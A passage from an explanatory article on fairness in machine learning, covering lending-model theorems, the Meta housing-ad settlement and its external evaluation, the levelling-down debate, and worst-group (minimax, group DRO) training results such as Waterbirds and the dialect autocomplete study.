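Forbidding the bank to use group membership can be worse than any welfare-equalising rule. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with one yes-or-no feature. In group 0, people with the feature have a 1/3 chance of repaying and people without it have a 2/3 chance. In group 1, these chances are reversed. If the bank requires at least a 3/5 chance of repayment and knows which group each applicant belongs to, it lends to half of each group. If it can't use group membership, every applicant appears to have a 1/2 chance of repaying, so it lends to nobody, and both groups and the bank are worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues also cite a news report on insurance in the EU, where insurers have had to ignore sex when setting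 premiums since December 2012. The gap between what men and women paid later widened.

The theorem also fails if the bank has to use a simple model. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study a support vector machine that separates accepted from rejected applicants with a single straight boundary. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are accepted, and show that tightening a limit on the disparity between groups can lower both groups' acceptance rates. They warn against always preferring the classifier with the smaller disparity, since both groups might be better off with the other one.

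This is consistent with Ben-Porat and colleagues' result because their bank can choose any policy, including a random mixture of two others. Their proof that revenue has a single peak depends on that freedom, which a learner restricted to one straight boundary lacks. Hu and Chen's learner also limits a proxy for the disparity, not the disparity itself, which is harder to compute. Real lenders are probably somewhere in between, with flexible models but legal limits on how they use them.

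### Measuring what people gain

A regulator could try to reduce the mismatch by measuring utility. Ben-Porat and colleagues show how a bank could use a sample of borrowers' true utilities, together with estimates of utility and profit for everybody else, to approximately equalise true welfare. If utilities and profits are at most 1 and the estimates are off by η on average, their bound on the remaining welfare gap is

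2 × √(6 × (1/s₀ + 1/s₁) × η)

where s₀ and s₁ are the groups' shares of the population. For two equal groups and an average error of 0.01, the bound is 0.98, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale that ends at 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would require an average error of about 0.0001, and smaller groups need even better estimates. The actual gap may be far below the bound, but it is hard to see how a regulator could measure the value of a loan anywhere near that precisely. Ranking the groups correctly is a more realistic goal.

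### What happens after the loan

The model of Ben-Porat and colleagues ends after the bank makes one round of decisions. Liu and colleagues go one step further and measure how a lending policy changes a group's average credit score. In their model, a borrower's score rises after repaying a loan, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal.

As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with its best borrowers, the group's average score rises, peaks and then falls, eventually below where it started. Liu and colleagues assume the bank is at least as cautious as the borrowers' interests require, because it loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan. Under this assumption, a bank without a fairness rule may lend too little but never lowers a group's average score. A fairness rule can make the bank lend past the peak. Demographic parity is most likely to do this when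 the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then keeps lending to the large group at nearly the old rate and raises the small group's rate to match.

Suppose that at the invented bank, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. On average, the 600 women with a 90% chance of repaying gain 52.5 points each, while the 200 women who get loans only because of the rule lose 37.5 points each. The equal-approval rule therefore gives women more loans but lowers the average gain across all women from 31.5 points to 24. The men's average gain also falls, from 42.75 points to 42.

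If utility means the change in a borrower's credit score, the regulator is right that women are the disadvantaged group, but the rule still hurts them. The theorem does not apply because it assumes that utility is never negative, and some loans now have negative utility on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues remark that allowing negative values would not change their results, but this example shows that the theorem needs the assumption when u and v differ. The regulator also cannot rely on borrowers to turn down bad loans, because they may overestimate their chances of repaying.

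A regulator that equalised score gains directly would neither help nor hurt women. Women already have the highest average gain these loans can give, so the bank could only comply by refusing loans to men.

Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score gain while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This requires a good prediction of how a loan will affect each borrower. They also find that ordinary fairness rules do better when the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The bank then lends to that group too rarely, so a rule that encourages more lending is less likely to make it lend too much.

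In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy might also benefit the bank in the long run. If a bank loses 5 from a default and gains 1 from a repaid loan, it lends only to people with at least an 83% chance of repaying. If repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the score on average when the chance of repaying is above 67%. Loans to people between those two thresholds cost the bank money at first but tend to raise their scores, and the bank may profit when these people return as better customers.

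They simulated this with US credit scores for white and Black applicants, who made up 88% and 12% of the data. Each lending policy minimised a weighted combination of the bank's loss and unfairness. They then applied the policy, updated everyone's scores and measured loss and unfairness again. Under a "Rawlsian" definition of fairness, which considers only the worse-off group's rejection rate, for any fairness weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was at least as good for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score Black applicants needed for a loan fell from about 655 to 580, and the minimum for white applicants did not change.

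Under an "egalitarian" definition, which penalises the difference between the groups' rejection rates, the bank could also reduce unfairness by rejecting more white applicants, and the minimum score for them rose from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants were the large majority, the profit lost on them outweighed any gain from lending to more Black applicants, and the bank did best by ignoring fairness.

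The bank's later results don't reliably show whether borrowers benefited. In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants then made them less creditworthy on average, yet the bank's accuracy improved because it could correctly reject the people its loans had damaged. This improvement disappeared when the measure was profit instead of accuracy.

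Developers can also build delayed effects into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called ELF, which keeps the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses, such as 5%. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that methods of this kind estimate a new policy's effects by reweighting records of what happened to people after earlier decisions. Reweighting cannot estimate how a loan would affect people the bank has always refused, who are often the people a fairness rule is supposed to reach.

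## Meta's housing advertisements: parity that can lower access for everyone

In 2022, the US government obtained a parity rule for Meta, the revenue-maximising company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to show most housing ads to men and women, and to people of different races, in roughly the proportions in which they were eligible to see them. An outside reviewer found that Meta met its targets. But Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta's method makes ads more expensive, so the same budget reaches about 10% fewer people. In some of their tests, the ads reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

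The dispute began when ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. Meta has restricted such options since 2019, but an advertiser's choices only determine who is eligible to see an ad. The advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone eligible, so Meta's algorithms select the people they predict will respond.

The Justice Department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on race and sex, which would violate the Fair Housing Act. In the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. It also paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Act then allowed, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

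### Measuring who sees an ad

Each time an ad appears on somebody's screen, Meta counts one impression. The settlement compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with the share it would have had if the ad had gone evenly to everyone eligible:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's eligible share − group's actual share|

Suppose men and women should each get 50% of an ad's impressions, but men get 40% and women 60%. The variance (not the statistical measure of the same name) is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 100 would have to go to men instead of women to bring the variance to zero.

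The settlement calculates a group's eligible share by weighting each person in the audience by the number of ads Meta showed them in the previous 30 days. If an audience is half men but the men see half as many ads as the women, the men's eligible share is only a third. The weighting is practical because Meta can't show an ad to somebody who isn't using its apps, but it means that people who use them less are given less weight.

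Users report their own sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from a person's surname and area of residence, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method produces probabilities, and Meta assigns people to groups using a 50% threshold. Meta may therefore count a Black woman as white if her surname is common among white Americans and she lives in a mostly white area.

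Meta uses four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. It counts both Asian Americans and Native Americans as "other", so an ad could reach only one of these two groups without affecting the variance.

The settlement also treats sex and race separately, so it can miss gaps between combinations of the two, like the one in Kearns and colleagues' example. If Black women, Black men, white women and white men each account for a quarter of the eligible impressions, an ad shown only to Black men and white women would have zero variance for both sex and race, but 50% variance across the four combinations.

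The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit, so some ads may exceed it. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the department consented. The table shows the targets for ads with at least 1,000 impressions and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

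| | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets apply when the count includes every ad with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. Guidehouse calculated the same percentages as Meta, but from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. The results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for race, but Guidehouse accepted that threshold as standard practice.

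### How the system changes the bids

Ads compete for each space on a user's screen in an automatic auction. Meta ranks them by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Most advertisers only set a budget and leave Meta to bid for them.

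The new system multiplies the bid by a number above or below one. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of 5, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11, so it loses to an ad worth 0.12. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the landlord's ad is worth 0.13 and wins. The system can also lower bids for users in a group that has already received more than its share.

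The system does this without information about any individual's race or sex. Meta (2023) says it trained the system on past data using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system receives a measurement of the ad's variance, with random noise added to protect privacy. It combines this with limited information about the next user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance, and repeats the process as the ad runs.

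Meta can reduce the variance by raising bids for the underserved group, which buys impressions at a higher price, or by lowering bids for the other group, which gives up impressions that may have been cheap. The settlement does not specify how much of each Meta should do.

### What the settlement permits

The settlement counts impressions, but someone looking for a home benefits mainly from the first time they see an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad.

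This is the kind of utility mismatch that Ben-Porat and colleagues describe. The rule treats every impression as equally valuable, but the second or fiftieth impression shown to the same person is worth close to nothing. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

Another weakness is that the targets give every ad the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could in theory meet them with small ads, without correcting the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions. The target for a 10% variance by race lets 19% of ads miss the limit. If these were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions. At the 5% limit, which 39% of ads may miss, the figure rises to 90%.

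Housing ads may have a different mix of sizes, and there is no evidence that Meta selects ads in this way. Guidehouse could check, because Meta gives it the number of impressions for each ad.

The settlement also sets no minimum for the total number of people an ad reaches, so Meta can comply by levelling down.

### Running the same ad with and without the system

To find out what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and declared one of each pair to be a housing ad, which switches the system on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each pair on three audiences to measure race and three to measure sex, which made 36 pairs in all.

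Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the ads averaged about 1,500 impressions. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, so for the tests of race, the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location.

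The system reduced the racial disparity. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 when it was used. The variance by sex was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system, so there was less to correct.

Meta does not publish the eligible shares, so these figures depend on an estimate. The researchers based theirs on the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on, which is somewhat circular and favours the system. However, their estimate of 42% Black and 45% male is close to the 43% and 45% they got by checking how many voters on their lists Meta could match to accounts.

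Alongside the improvement, ads with the system on, on average, reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per 1,000 people reached. Imana and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages. The two ads in each pair also had to run on different audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could explain part of the difference in any one pair.

In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the bank pays for the fairness rule out of its profits. In Meta's case, the advertiser spends about the same amount with or without the system, so Meta's revenue from the ad hardly changes. Instead, advertisers reach fewer people for their money, and some people no longer see the ad. Meta would lose money only if higher prices drove advertisers away, so it has little reason to look for a method that raises prices less.

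For the hair product ad, the researchers also compared the number of people reached in each group. The product's stereotypical customers are Black women, and the system reduced the number of Black users and women who saw the ad, as expected. But in four of the six pairs, the number of people reached in the other group also fell. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot of access and the other did not gain a matching amount.

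Ben-Porat and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the bank in their model can always make another loan, whereas an advertiser has a fixed budget. When impressions become more expensive, that budget buys fewer of them. Still, six pairs for one product are weak evidence of how often this happens, especially as three of the four cases were comparisons by sex, where most ads had little disparity to correct.

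Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but without the settlement's targets. The researchers tested this extension with the hair product ad on three audiences. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the ad's impressions went to Black users. When they declared it a housing ad, the share fell to 43% or 44%, close to the eligible share. When they declared it a job or credit ad, the share was still 55% to 60%, and the variance remained above the 10% limit for housing. The test used only one ad, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference.

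### Splitting the budget

If equal access always made ads this much more expensive, a 10% loss of reach might be acceptable to remove a large racial disparity. Imana and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could avoid the loss. They split the $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In 36 tests with the same six ads, they compared this with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system.

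In the vast majority of tests, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The researchers plot the individual results but do not give an average, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They also do not report the variance of the split campaigns. An equal budget does not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The tests did not include four campaigns with a random split, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from separating the groups and how much from running several small campaigns instead of one large one.

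Splitting the budget at least gives Black women a share of their own, although the researchers report results only separately by race and by sex. Splitting would be harder with more attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes would divide the $20 into 1,024 budgets of about two cents each.

Landlords could not split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta forbids them to target housing ads by sex or race. Meta would have to do it for them, using its guess about each person's race to assign that person to a campaign. Its present system avoids using race at the individual level. The researchers do not propose budget-splitting as a final solution, but their results cast doubt on whether all of the loss of reach was necessary.

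They also suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions. That would be a weak no-harm condition, since impressions could still fall for a particular group.

### Is levelling down always wrong?

Levelling down seems perverse because it makes some people worse off without benefiting anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit used it to object to egalitarianism in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in at least one way. An egalitarian would therefore have to accept that blinding everyone who can see would be good in one way, because it would end the inequality between the sighted and the blind.

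Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. How the recipient compares with other people doesn't matter. If an ad reaches fewer people in every group and nobody benefits in some other way, then on the priority view nothing about the change is good, even if the groups are now equal.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raised the objection against parity rules in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that much of the research on fair machine learning adopts strict equality by default, without measuring or justifying the losses. They would instead set a minimum rate for every group, which a developer can meet only by raising the rates of groups below it. For housing ads, a regulator could require each ad to reach a minimum number of people in each group per $100 spent.

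Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Without Leveling Down* that levelling down is also harder to notice when there are many intersecting groups. Suppose a model's accuracy for the best-off group falls by 30 percentage points and nothing else changes. With two groups of equal size, overall accuracy falls by 15 points, which any developer would notice. With 1,024 groups of equal size, it falls by 0.03 points.

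A common measure of intersectional fairness can give a better score to the worse model, because it uses only the ratio between the best-off and worst-off groups. If one model correctly identifies 50% of positive cases in its worst-off group and 60% in its best-off group, and another identifies 65% and 95%, the first model scores better, although the second is better for both groups. Maheshwari and colleagues tested several popular fairness methods and found that these tended to level down more with intersecting groups, and showed no consistent improvement over a model with no fairness constraint. They propose a measure that also includes the model's performance on the worst-off group.

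In reply to Parfit, the egalitarian Larry Temkin accepts that equality can be good even when it benefits nobody, but treats it as one value among several. Blinding the sighted would then be better in one way but far worse overall, so egalitarians don't have to recommend it. Parfit also recognised that some people object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, and his argument doesn't affect them. Discrimination law takes roughly this view. If Meta's algorithms select who sees a housing advertisement partly by race, that is a reason to stop them even if nobody sees more housing advertisements as a result.

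Another reply is that relative standing can affect what people get. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift made this argument in 2006 about positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them others have. A degree, for example, is worth less in the job market if every other applicant has one.

A housing ad can work in the same way, because only one household can rent a given flat. In an extreme case, 700 white people and 300 Black people see an ad for a flat, and each is equally likely to get it, so the chance that it goes to a Black tenant is 30%. If the ad instead reaches 290 people from each group, fewer people in each group see it, but the chance of a Black tenant rises to 50%. Somebody rents the flat in either case, so levelling down the ad's audience does not reduce the number of people who find a home.

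This defence of the settlement seems stronger than it did at first, but it has limits. The settlement's definition of a housing ad includes ads for mortgages and home insurance, and one person's mortgage doesn't usually prevent another person from getting one. For those ads, a fall in reach is just a loss. The tests also measured only who saw the ads, not who applied for anything or got it. And if both groups lose access in the same proportion, their relative chances don't change.

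Levelling down can also lower a group's standing. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ruled against segregating them. Black and white residents were then treated the same, since neither could use the pools, but few people would have taken the closure as a sign of equal respect.

### Two defences, and the end of the term

The US Department of Justice concluded in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023) that the system would substantially reduce variance by sex and race. The tests two years later support this for race. The department also noted that the agreement put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time. It had sued over who received housing ads, not how many people did, so a remedy for unequal delivery matched its complaint.

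Meta called the system a significant technological advance and stressed that it protects users' privacy. It conceded that a system with several goals is unlikely to achieve all of them perfectly, that the system has little opportunity to correct disparities in ads with few impressions, and that its measurements are delayed. It also described the choice of baseline as an open question. Meta published these comments in January 2023, so they do not address the later findings about reach and cost.

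The settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report on it, and the court no longer has jurisdiction to enforce the terms. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running.

The restrictions on advertisers seem to have survived. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still prevents housing advertisers from selecting people by sex or postcode, and fixes the age range at 18 to 65 and over. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, recorded only trivial edits to a Meta page on these ads between late June and August 1. But these rules control who is eligible to see an ad, and the department's complaint about delivery concerned how Meta's algorithms choose which of those people see it.

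During the term, the government had agreed not to sue Meta over the same allegations. It now appears free to sue over more recent conduct, though the April 2025 executive order gives disparate-impact cases low priority.

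## Training for the worst-off group

Meta's system met its parity targets even when an ad reached fewer people in both groups. A developer can instead ignore the gap between groups and concentrate on whichever group the model serves worst. This means calculating each group's average loss under each available model, then choosing the model whose highest group loss is lowest:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups of (the group's average loss)

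In the example of the bank with 90% of applicants in one group and 10% in the other, the highest group error is 30% under the first model and 10% under the second, so the bank would pick the second. The second model makes 70 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants than the first.

Computer scientists call this minimax group fairness, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). "Robust" refers to another benefit, protection against changes in the mix of groups. With the second model, the bank's average error stays at or below 10% whatever the mix of applicants, while with the first it could rise to 30%. Konti and colleagues argue that this matters in medicine because, when researchers group patients by which tests they have had, the mix in the training data depends on what doctors happened to order, and it may change.

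Hashimoto and colleagues compare the approach to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. The analogy is imperfect because training measures loss, not welfare, and the choice of loss determines which group counts as worst off. The census income model described at the start made more errors overall for men but missed a larger share of high earners among women. Worst-group training would prioritise men if the loss counted all errors, and women if it counted only missed high earners.

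Some losses can also be minimised by a useless model. For example, a classifier that always answers "no" has a false positive rate of zero in every group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) therefore caps each group's false positive rate and minimises average error within that cap. In a test on predicting reoffending from Florida arrest records, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Average error was 39% with a cap of 5%, and 44% with a cap of zero.

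### Shifting weight to the group with the highest loss

Diana and colleagues find the minimax model by repeating ordinary training with changing weights.

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' losses.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η (eta) is a step size that shrinks over time. The group with the highest loss gains the most weight.
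4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. For each decision, use one of the models from all the rounds, chosen at random.

The bank starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so training selects the first model. With η fixed at 1 for simplicity, the small group's weight relative to the large group's grows by a factor of e^(0.30 − 0.05), or about 1.28, each round. After two rounds, the small group has more than 13% of the weight and training switches to the second model. It never switches back, because the small group still has the higher error. After 100 rounds, the lottery contains the first model twice and the second 98 times, which gives the small group an error of 10.4%.

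Diana and colleagues prove that, with K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group loss within ε of the lowest possible. For ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds for two groups and 35,000 for a thousand. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for the current weights. Linear regression can do this exactly, but no efficient method can do it for most classifiers. Developers therefore train those classifiers on a smoother substitute for the error rate, and the guarantee covers only the substitute.

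The weights are never negative, which is a practical advantage over algorithms that equalise errors. Those algorithms may have to give a group a negative weight, which rewards mistakes, to raise its error to match another group's.

Retraining a large neural network thousands of times would take too much computation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead update the group weights and the network together, in small steps, during a single training run. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

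A group's size doesn't reduce its protection, unlike in the size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues. A group with 1% of the records determines the choice of model if it has the highest loss. But a small group's loss in the training data may be far from its true loss. Leaving aside constants and a small extra term, Diana and colleagues bound the difference by

√(d × log n / n)

where n is the number of records from the group and d is the VC dimension of the models. For d = 10, this is about 0.68 with 100 records and 0.10 with 10,000. The guarantee for new people is therefore weakest for the smallest group.

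A developer who finds that the strict objective raises average error too much can accept a higher maximum group error. If the bank allowed up to 20% error in each group, its best policy would be to toss a coin between the two models for each applicant, giving group errors of 6.5% and 20% and an average of 7.85%. Diana and colleagues have a second algorithm for this version, but its theoretical guarantee is of little practical use because the proof requires about 250 billion rounds for two groups and ε = 0.01.

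### Which gaps remain

The second model has error rates of 8% and 10% on the bank's two groups. This difference would violate a parity rule, but worst-group training would close it only if doing so helped the small group.

Every group does at least as well under a minimax model as under any model with equal errors across groups. If a model gives every group an error of 12%, the minimax model's highest group error is at most 12%, so no group does worse.

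Diana and colleagues found a large difference between minimax training and equalising errors on the Florida arrest records, with groups defined by race and by sex. On the training data, the minimax model had an error of about 32.5% for its worst group and as low as 29.5% for others. Equalising the errors left every group worse off, with errors of 38% or 39%. In another comparison, models predicted hourly bicycle hire in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Equalising the errors made the predictions worse for winter and autumn and no better for spring and summer.

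The minimax objective doesn't rule out this kind of levelling down. The two bicycle models had the same highest loss, so the objective rates them equally. A developer needs a second rule to break such ties. Diana and colleagues choose the model with the lowest average error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, a 2021 paper, proposes minimising the highest group loss, then the second highest, and so on. If one model has group errors of 10%, 9% and 2%, and another has 10%, 6% and 6%, this rule picks the second. The average-error rule would pick the first if the third group were large enough.

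With only two groups, minimax and parity often give the same result. If a developer can keep trading accuracy in one group for accuracy in the other, they minimise the higher error by making the two errors equal, unless the worse-off group already has the best available model. With more groups, the highest errors tend to become equal while others stay lower. When Diana and colleagues predicted crime rates for US communities grouped by their largest racial group, three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and the mostly white communities had a slightly lower one.

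### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input, which helps lenders and insurers that are not allowed to use protected attributes. But the developer needs a group label for each training record. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which adapts the method to training under privacy limits, still requires these labels.

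Many online services don't know their users' race or dialect. For such cases, Hashimoto and colleagues developed a method that requires only a minimum group size. Suppose a group makes up at least a share α of users. Pick a cut-off η (here a level of loss, not a step size) and calculate how far each user's loss exceeds it, counting zero for anyone below. The average of the squared excess within the group is at most 1/α times the average over all users, because the group's total can't be larger than everyone's total. It follows that

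group's average loss ≤ η + √(average squared excess over all users ÷ α)

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a bound of this form with a larger constant. Their method chooses the model and the cut-off that minimise the bound. Users whose loss is below the cut-off don't influence the model, and squaring gives users with the largest losses the most influence.

Suppose 90% of users have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 0.6. With η = 0.1, the excess is 0.5 for a tenth of users, so the average squared excess is 0.025. If α is 10%, the bound is 0.1 + √(0.025/0.1) = 0.6, which equals the small group's loss even though the calculation doesn't use group membership.

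The bound works well here because everybody in a group has the same loss. It works badly if each decision is either right or wrong, because every mistake then has the same loss and the method can't distinguish mistakes concentrated in one group from mistakes spread across everyone. For the bank's first model, which has an average error of 7.5%, the tightest bound is about 87%, although the small group's error is 30%. For the second model, it is about 91%, although the small group's error is only 10%. Minimising the bound would therefore select the first model, just as average-loss training does.

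A graded loss, such as one based on the model's confidence, gives the method more information. Even so, Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had in mind services that people can abandon. In their model, a group's size changes in each round as follows:

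users next round = (current users × share who stay) + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose an app must use one setting for everybody. Half of its users prefer −1 and half prefer +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the app's setting and the one they prefer. Average-loss training picks the average preference, 0, so everyone has a loss of 1. If a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay, each group keeps 37% of its members, and equal numbers of newcomers to each group replace those who leave.

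This balance is unstable. If the first group reaches 51% of users, the setting moves to −0.02. The first group then keeps 38.3% of its members and the second 35.3%, so the imbalance grows and the setting moves further. Eventually the app suits the first group almost perfectly, and nearly all the newcomers from the second group leave at once. Minimising the higher of the two groups' losses would keep the setting at 0 whatever the mix, and the groups would return to equal size.

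Hashimoto and colleagues show that whether the feedback runs away like this depends on how strongly a change in the mix of groups affects each group's loss, and on how readily users leave. In their two-group simulation, the shrinking group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs of average-loss training. With their method, it stayed at about 80%. They also prove that a group will not fall below the minimum size if its loss stays low enough in every round, but they note that this condition is hard to check in practice.

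A fairness rule can fail to stop a group's share of users from declining, or even speed up the decline, if it equalises something other than what makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows this for several common rules. If people leave because of errors, equal losses keep the groups' shares stable, but equal acceptance rates may not. This form of utility mismatch changes who is in the next training set.

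To test their method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English. For each of five mixtures, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English, they trained one system to minimise average loss and another with their own method. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each using one of the systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change.

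For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who said they would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English. The users were workers copying tweets assigned to them, so many may not have spoken the dialect they were typing, and their answers about staying were hypothetical.

Satisfaction under the new method was higher for African-American English than for Standard-American English, which the researchers had not expected. The workers' comments suggested that they valued correct guesses of slang words more than correct guesses of common words. The training loss did not reflect this preference, and the mismatch happened to favour the minority dialect.

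### Waterbirds on land

The best-known results for worst-group training come from Sagawa and colleagues' work with photographs. They pasted pictures of birds onto new backgrounds and trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, so the network could do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A second task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed a blond man. Each task had four groups, one for each combination of the correct answer and an attribute, which was the background for birds and gender for celebrities.

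| Training method | Birds, average accuracy | Birds, worst group | Faces, average accuracy | Faces, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average-loss, strong regularisation | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, strong regularisation | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

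With standard settings, worst-group training made no difference for faces and helped only partly for birds. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so every group's training loss was close to zero and changing the groups' weights had little effect. The networks had memorised the rare images without learning anything that worked on new ones. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a toolkit for fair classification, likewise reports cases where training on average loss had already reached the minimax optimum, and minimax methods gave indistinguishable results.

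Regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data, here by penalising large parameters. With a penalty up to 10,000 times the usual strength, the networks could no longer fit every training image. Average-loss training concentrated the errors in the small groups, and for birds its accuracy on the worst group was much lower than before. Worst-group training spread the errors more evenly. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the stronger penalty.

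Accuracy on the smallest group of birds was still 15.4 percentage points lower for new images than for training images, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% for birds and 87.8% for faces, although average accuracy for birds fell to 93.7%.

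Giving each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size came close to these results. In a separate, wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group for birds and 83.3% for faces, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for worst-group training. But on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights did slightly worse than average-loss training (64.8% against 66.4%), while worst-group training reached 77.7%. Fixed weights can't adapt when a group is easy or hard to learn.

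### A stronger baseline

These gains look much less general in the NH-Fair benchmark. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared average-loss training with twelve other methods (their count, though their results list thirteen) on seven image datasets. They tuned every method separately for each dataset, with 100 to 200 trials each. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat average-loss training.

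The most consistent method was RandAugment, which wasn't designed for fairness. It randomly alters the training images, such as by rotating or shifting them, so the model trains on more varied examples. The table gives the score for the worse-off of two groups, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Groups | Average-loss | Worst-group | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair) | Sex | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
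| UTKFace (sex) | Race | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
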